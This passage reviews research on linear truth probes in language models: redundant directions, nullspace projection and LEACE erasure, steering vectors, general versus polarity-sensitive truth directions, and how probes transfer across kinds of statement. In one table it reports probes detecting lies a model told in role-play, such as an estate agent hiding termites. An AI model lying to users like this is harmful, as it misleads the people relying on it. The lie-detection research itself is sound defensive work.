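Roger had also argued that the data weren't intrinsically redundant, since one direction contained all the linearly available information. Alex Mennen objected in the comments with an example in which each coordinate of an activation equals the same variable $X$ plus a tiny amount of independent noise. The average of the coordinates contains all the information about $X$, and subtracting it from every coordinate removes that information. But each coordinate by itself also measures $X$ almost perfectly, so the data are highly redundant.

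Roger answered with a simpler case, in which all true statements lie at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and all false ones at $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$. In 20 dimensions, this gives 20 perpendicular directions that each separate true from false perfectly. Deleting one coordinate leaves 19 directions that still work, but projecting out $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ moves every statement to the origin. Roger and Mennen agreed about the geometry and differed mainly over what "redundant" should mean. Mennen added that CCS hadn't failed by finding only part of the information, because its loss rewards sorting statements correctly, not finding all the information.

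### Two perpendicular directions that both work

The earlier example with two accurate probes 56 degrees apart shows that different directions can separate true from false even without exact copies. Projecting out the optimal direction, $(0.556,\ -0.831)$, still left a probe with 94.9% accuracy, while projecting out the mean difference, $(1, 0)$, left only 50%.

The 94.9% comes from the only direction left in the first case, $(0.831,\ 0.556)$. Truth shifts activations by ±0.831 along this direction, and their standard deviation within each group is 0.509.

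This direction and the optimal one both work because each captures part of the mean difference. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of their shares add up to 1: $0.556^2 + 0.831^2 = 1$. If 20 perpendicular directions captured equal shares, each would capture $1/\sqrt{20} = 0.22$ of the shift and lie 77 degrees from the mean difference. A share that small can still be enough to separate true from false, because accuracy depends on the shift relative to the noise. When the distance from the midpoint to each group's mean is 1, a direction with a shift of 0.22 is 92% accurate if the standard deviation along it is 0.16.

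Nothing here is specific to language models. One commenter on Roger's post simulated data with two informative coordinates and got the same pattern.

### Removing one classifier at a time

Recursive CCS is a version of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced to remove unwanted information such as gender from representations of text. INLP repeats two steps:

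1. Train a linear classifier on the current vectors and scale its direction $w$ to length one.
2. Replace every vector $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, which has no component along $w$.

The procedure stops when a new classifier can do no better than guessing the most common label. Each direction is perpendicular to all earlier ones. On word vectors, a linear classifier initially distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, a new classifier's accuracy was 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues took the number of rounds as evidence that gender spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

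But the number of rounds depends on how the procedure chooses its directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiment and got the same result in one round by projecting out the difference between the two groups' means, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. They explain that INLP's classifier maximizes the gap between the groups, so its direction depends on the points nearest the gap and little on where most of each group lies.

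INLP can also remove a lot of other information. In the two-dimensional case, the first round removes the optimal direction and the second removes the only remaining direction, which deletes the unrelated feature along with truth. Projecting out the mean difference keeps the second coordinate, where that feature still varies.

### What erasure guarantees

*LEACE* removes the information in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. For two groups with overall mean $\mu$, mean difference $\theta$ and optimal linear direction $w$, its formula reduces to

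$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \theta}\,\theta.$$

So LEACE uses both directions that the supervised methods find. It measures each activation along the optimal direction, then moves it along the mean difference.

In the two-dimensional case, projecting out the optimal direction in the ordinary way and applying LEACE both move every activation onto the line along $(0.831,\ 0.556)$. Ordinary projection moves activations at right angles to that line, so the true statements are centred at 0.831 along the line and the false ones at −0.831. LEACE moves them parallel to the mean difference, which centres both groups at 0.

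*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction used to read it. For a probe to register one unit of the feature, the dot product of the two vectors, $w \cdot \theta$, must equal 1, so if they are almost perpendicular, at least one of them has to be long. The paper also shows that if both lengths are close to 1, the two directions must nearly coincide.

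The theorem behind LEACE covers any linear predictor and any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. Because the loss is convex, replacing every activation with the mean of its group never raises a predictor's average loss. If the groups have the same mean, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the predictor can't do better than a constant guess.

However, a classifier can be accurate without having a low loss. Suppose that, along some direction, every false statement scores 0, while 90% of true statements score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. Yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of statements correctly if the groups are equally large, and AUROC is 0.90. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes this limit for AUROC, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe how outliers can make removing the mean difference ineffective. The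 mathematics therefore did not guarantee the fall to 50% accuracy in Roger's experiment, which also required activations without such extreme outliers.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes either. After the 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a small neural network still identified gender with 85% accuracy.

More recent models show the same contrast between the two kinds of removal. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. They tested GPT-2, GPT-2 Large, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B. Before any removal, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. Removing a single direction, which an algorithm chose to harm linear probes as much as possible, lowered AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51. After 32 rounds of INLP instead, AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

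Cho and colleagues treat the fall to chance as confirmation that correctness occupies a low-dimensional subspace that detection needs. But with only two groups, removing the mean difference is always enough to satisfy the theorem, however many dimensions truth occupies, so we can't infer that number from the result.

### Testing whether a model needs a direction

Researchers often remove a probe's direction while a model is running to test whether the model uses the information. The test is misleading if other directions carry the same information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example with the activation $(y, y)$. A probe reads the first copy of $y$, and the experimenter deletes that copy. Performance collapses if later layers read the first copy but doesn't change if they read the second. A new probe can still recover $y$ in both cases.

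Jiang tested this on small models trained for tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the odd-number task and one other, removing a single direction reduced the models' performance above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions that INLP found reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. So a model may still depend on the information a truth probe uses, even if removing the probe's direction doesn't change the model's answers.

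### Steering vectors that behave alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath similarly argue that experiments on outputs can't identify a unique steering vector. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of sensitivities of each score to each number in the activation. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. The same is true of $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions are equivalent.

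Their proposition has three stated assumptions: the model's computation is differentiable almost everywhere, the prompts are varied enough that different levels of a trait produce distinguishable activations, and steering can affect the output. None of these ensures that $v_0$ exists. A language model has tens of thousands of output scores and only a few thousand numbers in each activation, so $J$ could respond to every direction. $J$ also differs between prompts, and the same $v_0$ would have to work for all of them.

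To support the missing condition, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the dimensions along which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts. They found about 60 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They acknowledge that they didn't verify that later layers ignore the remaining dimensions. The count also couldn't have exceeded 199 if each prompt contributed one activation.

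Their experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a mean difference from 50 pairs of prompts, steered the model with it, and then steered again with a random perpendicular vector added. Separate classifiers scored the generated text for the trait. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and by 0.09 for truthfulness in both models. Differences below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. However, a later test with different sets of prompts gave differences of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, and they attribute these larger differences to noisy classifiers.

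They suggest that the perpendicular vectors had so little effect because most of a random vector should lie in dimensions that later layers ignore. They also expect the rest to change many output scores slightly but, unlike steering, not to consistently favour the trait.

The output scores support the second reason more than the first. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the scores by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118, so later layers clearly responded to that vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the scores even further, by 166. But replacing $v$ also removes its effect. If the two effects are perpendicular, we would expect a distance of $\sqrt{113^2 + 118^2} \approx 163$, so the larger number doesn't show that perpendicular vectors are special.

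Another of their comparisons raises doubts about how strongly the steering affected the traits. For sentiment in Llama, the mean difference and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54 but produced similar sentiment scores. If perpendicular components have no effect on sentiment, the principal component should have had about half the effect of the mean difference, in the opposite direction. The scores could then be similar only if both effects were close to zero.

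Cho and colleagues provide a clearer comparison, because they also steered along a perpendicular direction by itself. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, moving from one end of the steering range to the other changed the share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points along the learned direction and by −0.3 along the perpendicular one. The contrast was less clear in Gemma-2-2B, where the changes were 2.8 and −4.5 points.

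### From steering vectors to truth probes

The argument about steering doesn't carry over directly to probes, because a steering vector's effect depends on how later layers respond to the changed activations, while a probe only reads activations. A probe's scores depend on how activations vary across statements, so adding $u$ to its direction leaves its ranking of statements unchanged if $u \cdot h$ is the same for every statement, however later layers respond to $u$.

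When there are fewer statements than dimensions, there are always directions along which the statements don't vary. The 354 negated translations vary along at most 353 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. A probe's weights along the remaining 3,743 or more dimensions can change without affecting how it ranks these statements. A penalty on the length of $w$ makes the solution unique by setting those weights to zero. The data don't determine this choice, and new statements may vary along the same dimensions.

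The truthfulness experiment compared prompts asking for an accurate summary with prompts asking for plausible inventions, rather than true statements with false ones, so the resulting vector could represent an instruction to make things up. Still, as with any direction, a truth direction's effect on behaviour doesn't show that it is the only direction with that effect.

### One signal or several?

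Roger's 20 probes might all read one signal, or they might read several that happen to coincide on the test data. Removing the mean difference can't show which. On affirmative statements about cities, for example, one probe could track truth and another the close association between city and country. The mean difference includes both signals, so removing it disables both probes, just as it would if they read copies of the same signal.

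The probes' errors are more informative. If 20 probes are each 92% accurate and share the same noise, averaging their scores leaves accuracy at 92%. If their noise is independent and Gaussian, averaging two probes raises accuracy to 98%, and averaging all 20 removes nearly all errors. A commenter suggested to Roger that he try averaging probes, but he expected little improvement and left the experiment to others. No improvement would suggest that the probes share a single signal. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because one signal with separate noise in each direction, as in Mennen's example, would also produce it.

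An experimenter needs statements on which the signals should differ to show that there are several of them. Negated statements about cities would work for truth and association, since the two probes should classify them in opposite ways. Showing that directions are perpendicular isn't enough to show that they detect different signals. Ying and colleagues used a variant of INLP to extract five mutually perpendicular directions that were each accurate on every kind of truth they tested, and others that worked only on particular kinds. The five could all detect the same signal, but a direction that works on one kind of statement and fails on another must detect something more specific.

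## Is truth one direction or a low-dimensional subspace?

A single direction can separate true from false simple statements, both affirmative and negated, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements usually finds a different direction. Truth shifts the activations of affirmative and negated statements differently, so describing both shifts takes at least two dimensions. Studies that report a different number of dimensions often count something else, such as the directions that can change a model's answers.

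### Probes that fail on negations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about topics such as animals, companies and scientific facts. The probes were small neural networks based on an earlier design by Azaria and Mitchell. They were 81–83% accurate on affirmative statements about scientific facts and 72–77% accurate on those about companies when the tested topic was left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers.

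| Training statements | Negated facts | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, other topics only | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Affirmative, all topics, plus negations on one other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Accuracy was lower than that in five of the six cases covered by the first row, so the probes tended to get negations backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not more generally.

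### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that such probes find a mixture of two directions, only one of which works on negated statements. The authors used statements on six topics, including city locations, Spanish–English translations and chemical symbols, and made a negated version of each by inserting "not". Their main model was LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They took the activation at the final full stop in layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart.

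Let $\tau = +1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p = +1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ by

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation in that dataset. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, $t_P$, does so only for affirmative statements. For negated ones, it points the opposite way. They estimate both by ordinary least squares, which finds the vectors that minimise the total squared distance between $\hat a_{ij}$ and the actual activations.

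If the datasets are equally large and balanced between true and false, the solution is closely related to the mass-mean method. Let $\theta_A$ be the mass-mean direction for affirmative statements and $\theta_N$ the one for negated statements, each averaged over topics. The equation gives $\theta_A = 2(t_G + t_P)$ and $\theta_N = 2(t_G - t_P)$, so

$$t_G = \frac{\theta_A + \theta_N}{4}, \qquad t_P = \frac{\theta_A - \theta_N}{4}.$$

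The general direction is therefore the average of the two mass-mean directions, apart from its length.

### Why an affirmative-only probe reverses

A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction $t_G + t_P$. Suppose $t_G$ has length 2, $t_P$ has length 3 and they are perpendicular. After subtracting the dataset's average, a statement's score along $t_G + t_P$ is then $4\tau + 9\tau p$.

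| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'Uno' means 'one'. (true) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +13 |
| 'Dos' means 'enemy'. (false) | −1 | +1 | −1 | −13 |
| 'Dos' does not mean 'enemy'. (true) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| 'Uno' does not mean 'one'. (false) | −1 | −1 | +1 | +5 |

The probe separates the affirmative statements correctly and gives the false negation a higher score than the true one. In general, truth shifts a negated statement's score by

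$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2,$$

whatever the angle between $t_G$ and $t_P$. The probe works on negations if $t_G$ is longer, fails to separate them if the lengths are equal, and reverses if $t_P$ is longer.

In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Bürger and colleagues found that true and false negations do not separate along the affirmative direction, which suggests that $t_G$ and $t_P$ have similar lengths. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports a reversal in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.95 on the negated ones. The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine of −0.42, an angle of about 115 degrees. If those two directions are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$ in that model.

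Adding a few negated statements to the training data hardly changes this. If a fraction $q$ of the statements are negated, the mass-mean direction is proportional to $t_G + (1-2q)\,t_P$, so equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements would remove the polarity-sensitive component $t_P$ completely. For the second row of the earlier table, Levinstein and Herrmann trained on about 16,000 affirmative statements and, for the test on facts, 550 negated ones. With those numbers, a mass-mean direction would keep 93% of the polarity-sensitive component. Their probes were not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it may explain why the added negations helped so little.

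The table also suggests that $t_P$ may not represent truth at all. The product $\tau p$ is +1 whenever the sentence would be true without the word "not", and a feature for how closely "uno" and "one" are associated would follow the same pattern. Bürger and colleagues also found that true and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. This would fit an association feature, because word association is little help in deciding which number is smaller.

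### How much the two directions explain

Bürger and colleagues counted dimensions by averaging the true and false statements separately in each dataset, subtracting the dataset's overall average from each, and applying PCA to the resulting vectors. In a balanced dataset, the two vectors are exact opposites, so the dataset contributes one line, its mass-mean direction.

For the six affirmative datasets, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. It would explain 17% if the six directions were perpendicular and equally long. If the directions are equally long and every pair has the same cosine, 60% corresponds to a cosine of 0.52, or an angle of 59 degrees between the directions for any two topics. So even among affirmative statements, the "one direction" is a component shared by topic directions that differ considerably.

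With the negated datasets added, the first two components together explained just over 60%. The first had a cosine of 0.87 with $t_G$, and the second had a cosine of 0.93 with $t_P$. Statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a significant third component.

The remaining variance, nearly 40%, contains some information about truth. After projecting out both $t_G$ and $t_P$, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities with a linear probe. This is possible because $t_G$ and $t_P$ are averages over topics, so removing them leaves a part of the mean difference that is specific to cities. The claim that truth is two-dimensional therefore applies to what several topics share.

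### Accuracy of the general direction

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD), based on $t_G$. It computes a statement's position along $t_G$ and multiplies it by the square root of the number of tokens, because this value shrinks in longer statements. It also computes the position along a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements regardless of truth. A logistic regression on these two numbers then classifies the statement as true or false.

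The table compares TTPD with logistic regression on the full activations and with CCS, which received each statement paired with its negation. All three methods learned from both affirmative and negated statements. The ± values are standard deviations over different samples of training data.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9 ± 0.3% | 94.5 ± 0.7% | 82.3 ± 5.6% |
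| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1 ± 0.4% | 70.2 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 3.6% |
| Replies in role-play scenarios | 95 ± 2% | 79 ± 8% | 73 ± 12% |

In the role-play scenarios, the model sometimes had an incentive to lie. For example, it played an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The test used 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies.

TTPD was more accurate than logistic regression on new kinds of text, and its accuracy there varied much less between training samples. It was no more accurate on new topics. The comparison doesn't show how much of TTPD's advantage comes from $t_G$ and how much from the corrections for length and polarity.

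Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLaMA2-13B-chat and the LLaMA3-8B base model. The final version of *Truth is Universal* adds Mistral-7B.

### Does the polarity problem disappear in more capable models?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. For each of the six topics, they trained four types of probe (logistic regression, mass-mean, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network) on the affirmative statements and tested them on their negations. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success.

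| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues infer that the affirmative and general directions are more closely aligned in more capable models, and that weaker models may lack a consistent truth direction. The trend is clear, but they did not measure the angle between the directions, and an AUROC above 0.5 is a weak criterion. For a mass-mean probe, it requires only that $t_G$ be longer than $t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the affirmative direction can meet this criterion while being up to 45 degrees from the general one.

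A model can have a general truth direction even if its affirmative direction fails on negations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative direction reversed almost completely on negations, yet $t_G$ classified them well. There is stronger evidence against a general direction in Llama-2-7B. In the search for a suitable layer, true and false statements separated clearly in the early and middle layers for only one topic, translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that this model may represent truth differently in different domains.

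They left TTPD out of their main comparison, partly because its outputs on yes/no questions about a passage had a similar distribution to those of a mass-mean probe. The algebra above predicts this similarity, because a mass-mean direction fitted to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements is proportional to $t_G$.

### The same statements in different pairs

Methods that learn from pairs can find either $t_G$ or $t_P$, depending on how the experimenter pairs the statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* pairs statements of the same polarity, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and takes the direction along which the differences between their activations are largest. The difference is $\pm 2(t_G + t_P)$ plus noise for affirmative pairs and $\pm 2(t_G - t_P)$ plus noise for negated pairs. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs, the method finds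 the direction of whichever is longer, $t_G$ or $t_P$, provided they are perpendicular.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dominant direction had a cosine of 0.96 with $t_P$ and only 0.16 with $t_G$. A truth probe that used this direction on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements would swap true and false for one of the two types. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, however, the first principal component of the class averages was close to $t_G$, so which direction is more prominent may also depend on the model.

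CCS can avoid this problem by pairing each statement with its negation. After normalisation, the two scores along a direction $w$ are $\tau\,w\cdot(t_G+t_P)$ and $-\tau\,w\cdot(t_G-t_P)$, which sum to $2\tau\,w\cdot t_P$. The consistency term pushes this sum towards zero and so favours directions perpendicular to $t_P$. Two label-free methods could therefore find perpendicular directions in activations of the same statements.

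### One axis on mixed material

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also compares its axis, fitted to affirmative pairs, with a logistic-regression probe on the full activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Material | AUROC, axis | AUROC, probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of often obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

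The paper attributes the gap to truth-related information outside a single direction. On this view, truth takes up more dimensions when the model hasn't learned the facts, and still more when the material is varied.

However, a logistic-regression probe also scores statements along a single direction, even though it draws on many dimensions. The gap shows that the axis with the largest differences is not the best direction for classifying and is a much worse choice on mixed material, so the choice of method matters more when the statements are more varied. Variation unrelated to truth could produce the same gap even if truth shifted every activation in the same way.

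### True, false and neither

If truth lies on one line, we might expect a probe for "is true" and a probe for "is false" to point in opposite directions. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested this on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. The statements were about city locations, uses of medicines and word meanings, in affirmative and negated forms. They added a third class, "neither", for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The models can't have learned whether these are true.

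They trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else, another for false statements and a third for "neither". They used both an ordinary support vector machine on the last token and their own method, sAwMIL, which examines every token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", sAwMIL looks for the signal in "Latvia", because the sentence has no truth value before that word.

The "is true" and "is false" directions were not exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that the two directions had an effective rank of 1.73 for the support vector machine and 1.93 for sAwMIL. Effective rank is close to 1 if two directions lie nearly on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. Under the usual definition and with directions of length one, these values correspond to cosines of about −0.82 and −0.50, or angles of about 145 and 120 degrees.

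Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models represent truth and falsehood as related concepts that span a subspace. But the third class can produce such angles even if true and false statements differ along only one line. Suppose the average activations are $(1, 0)$ for true statements, $(-1, 0)$ for false ones and $(0, -1.73)$ for invented ones ("neither"), which makes all three equally far apart. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each gives $(1.5,\ 0.87)$ for "is true" and $(-1.5,\ 0.87)$ for "is false". The cosine between these two directions is −0.50. They share a vertical component because both probes must also separate their class from the invented statements.

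For sAwMIL, the tokens that come before the statement has a truth value could have a similar effect, since both probes must exclude those too. The result therefore shows that a single true–false line can't capture everything a model represents about a statement, including whether the model recognises the things named, but not that separating known truths from known falsehoods requires two dimensions.

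This also limits what TTPD can do. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that TTPD and other two-class probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even after they added a way for the probes to abstain.

### Several directions that change a model's answers

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, counted the directions that can change what a model answers. They asked Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models to reply "Yes" or "No" to factual statements, and searched for vectors that met three conditions:

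- Adding the vector makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements.
- Removing it makes the model answer "No" to true statements.
- Removing it barely changes responses to unrelated instructions.

They searched for sets of up to five perpendicular vectors with these properties. Each set defines a cone, which contains every weighted sum of the vectors in which no weight is negative. To test a cone, they drew 64 random directions from it, removed each from the activations at every layer and token, and measured how often answers to true statements switched to "No".

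| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

The three larger models therefore have at least five perpendicular directions that can reverse these answers. But these directions could all affect a single signal, for the same reason that many perpendicular probes can read the same signal.

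The directions might also control agreement rather than truth. Adding them produces "Yes" and removing them produces "No", as would happen with a direction for saying "Yes". Negated statements or questions with the opposite wording could help distinguish the two, because "No" would then sometimes affirm a fact. When Yu and colleagues allowed any output, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the vectors affect more than particular English words, but they could still promote agreement.

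Yu and colleagues also compared the vectors with the difference of means. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector in each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with it, and the others had cosines smaller than 0.00000001 in absolute value. They take this as evidence that the difference of means captures only one part of a larger truth subspace. But random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have cosines of about 0.017 in absolute value. The much smaller values almost certainly arose because the search procedure kept those vectors perpendicular to the difference of means, so they are not evidence about the model.

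### Why the numbers of dimensions differ

The choice of statements limits how many dimensions an experiment can find. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding a second dimension did not improve AUROC on affirmative pairs of common facts (0.938 with one dimension, 0.931 with two). Negated statements reveal $t_P$ as a separate direction, and invented statements add a contrast between familiar and unfamiliar things.

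Ying and colleagues found some directions that work on only one kind of truth, so including more kinds, such as fictional or ethical truth, can reveal more directions. The number of directions found therefore depends partly on how many kinds of statement the experimenter includes.

The result also depends on which token is probed. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* normally probes the model at the full stop, which is identical in both sentences of a pair. Without the full stop, the last token belongs to the word that makes the sentence true or false, such as "star" or "planet". Across six models, dropping the full stop reduced the average AUROC gap between the single axis and the full probe from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then appears almost one-dimensional, but the paper attributes this to the identity of the final word. Even before the first layer, the axis had an average AUROC of 0.534, compared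 with 0.500 when the full stop was present.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that reading the full stop assumes the model carries the truth signal to the end of the sentence. A probe on the last token may miss information that was present earlier, while one that reads every token must also learn to recognise where a claim becomes true or false.

Finally, the studies define truth differently. Bürger and colleagues use factual labels, so their directions describe how activations differ between true and false statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad want to measure whether the model's own knowledge supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Yu and colleagues define a truth direction as one that changes the model's answer. These definitions give nearly the same result for simple facts that a model knows and reports correctly. For a common misconception that the model has learned, the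 factual label is "false", but the model's knowledge may support the statement and the model may answer "Yes".

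## Does a direction found on one kind of statement work on others?

A direction found on one kind of statement often works on another if both kinds are plain factual statements and the language model is fairly large. A direction fitted to one dataset often does much worse on exam questions, on a model's own answers, or on lies told to please a user. Training on many datasets at once usually helps, but the resulting probe may reflect something the datasets share, or it may combine several directions that each work on only a few of them.

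### From one statement family to another

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities or numbers and tested them on all their other datasets, which included more varied claims about companies and general knowledge. The probes did better when trained on a set of statements together with its opposite than when trained on one set alone. Adding negated city statements mainly helped with negated translations, which also contain "not". Adding "smaller" comparisons to "larger" ones also helped, although most of the test statements did not resemble number comparisons.

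They attribute this to features, such as the close association between a city and its country, that match truth in one family of statements and falsehood in its opposite. A probe trained on both families has to give more weight to features that match truth in both.

Model size also mattered. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations along the two directions of greatest variance. In Llama-2-7B, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In Llama-2-13B, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements. In Llama-2-70B, the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models represent more general concepts.

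### What wording alone can predict

A probe's accuracy tells us little about a language model if a statement's truth value can be predicted from its wording alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested for this by training ordinary text classifiers on Marks and Tegmark's statements. The classifiers use only weighted counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences, so their only information about the world comes from the training labels.

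On most datasets they were close to chance, with 46% accuracy on city locations and 53% on claims about companies. They did somewhat better on translations (65%) and general claims (62%). But they reached 99% on "larger" comparisons and 97% on "smaller" ones.

The design of the number comparisons explains why. The "larger" family pairs 45 numbers between 51 and 99 in every possible order, so 43 of the 44 statements that end in "larger than fifty-two" are true. A classifier can learn which number words go with "true" in each position without knowing what the numbers mean. A probe's 99% accuracy on held-out statements from the same family is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

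Garg then repeated four of the transfer tests, training each text classifier on the same families as the probe. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy with that of the published mass-mean probes.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Llama-2-13B probe | Llama-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negations | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
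| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger" | "Smaller" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the first two rows, wording doesn't help tell true statements from false ones, and the probes are almost perfect. Garg measures the share of the possible improvement over wording that a probe achieves. For the first row, this share is $(0.97 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49) = 0.94$.

The last row shows why 50% is not always the right reference point. The text classifier learned that "than fifty-two" goes with "true", but only one of the 44 "smaller" statements with that ending is true, so it gets the "smaller" family exactly backwards. The Llama-2-13B probe behaves almost the same way, so it probably tracks whether the first number is bigger. The Llama-2-70B probe scores close to chance, even though both families separate in the same direction in that model. Both can be true if a probe trained only on "larger" statements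 mixes a shared truth direction with a direction that tracks which number is bigger, because the two components would then roughly cancel on "smaller" statements.

The result in the third row has a different cause. Every city and country pair appears again in the negated family with the opposite label, so a classifier that memorises pairs will mislabel the negated statements. The larger model's probe was less accurate here, so size doesn't guarantee better transfer.

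A wording-only baseline can't rule out that a probe detects plausible text instead of truth. Such a probe would do well in the first row, because true translation statements also tend to be more probable text. It would do badly in the second row, because the correlation between truth and log probability is −0.89 for negated translations in Llama-2-70B. The 96% and 99% in the second row are therefore better evidence that the direction tracks truth.

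### Probes that fail on other tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested more varied material and found much less transfer. They used seven datasets: three of general-knowledge questions, one of reading comprehension, one of biology questions and two of mathematical word problems. They had a model answer each question and another language model judge whether the answer was correct, then trained a logistic-regression probe to predict that judgement from the first model's activation at the end of the answer. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they found similar patterns in Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

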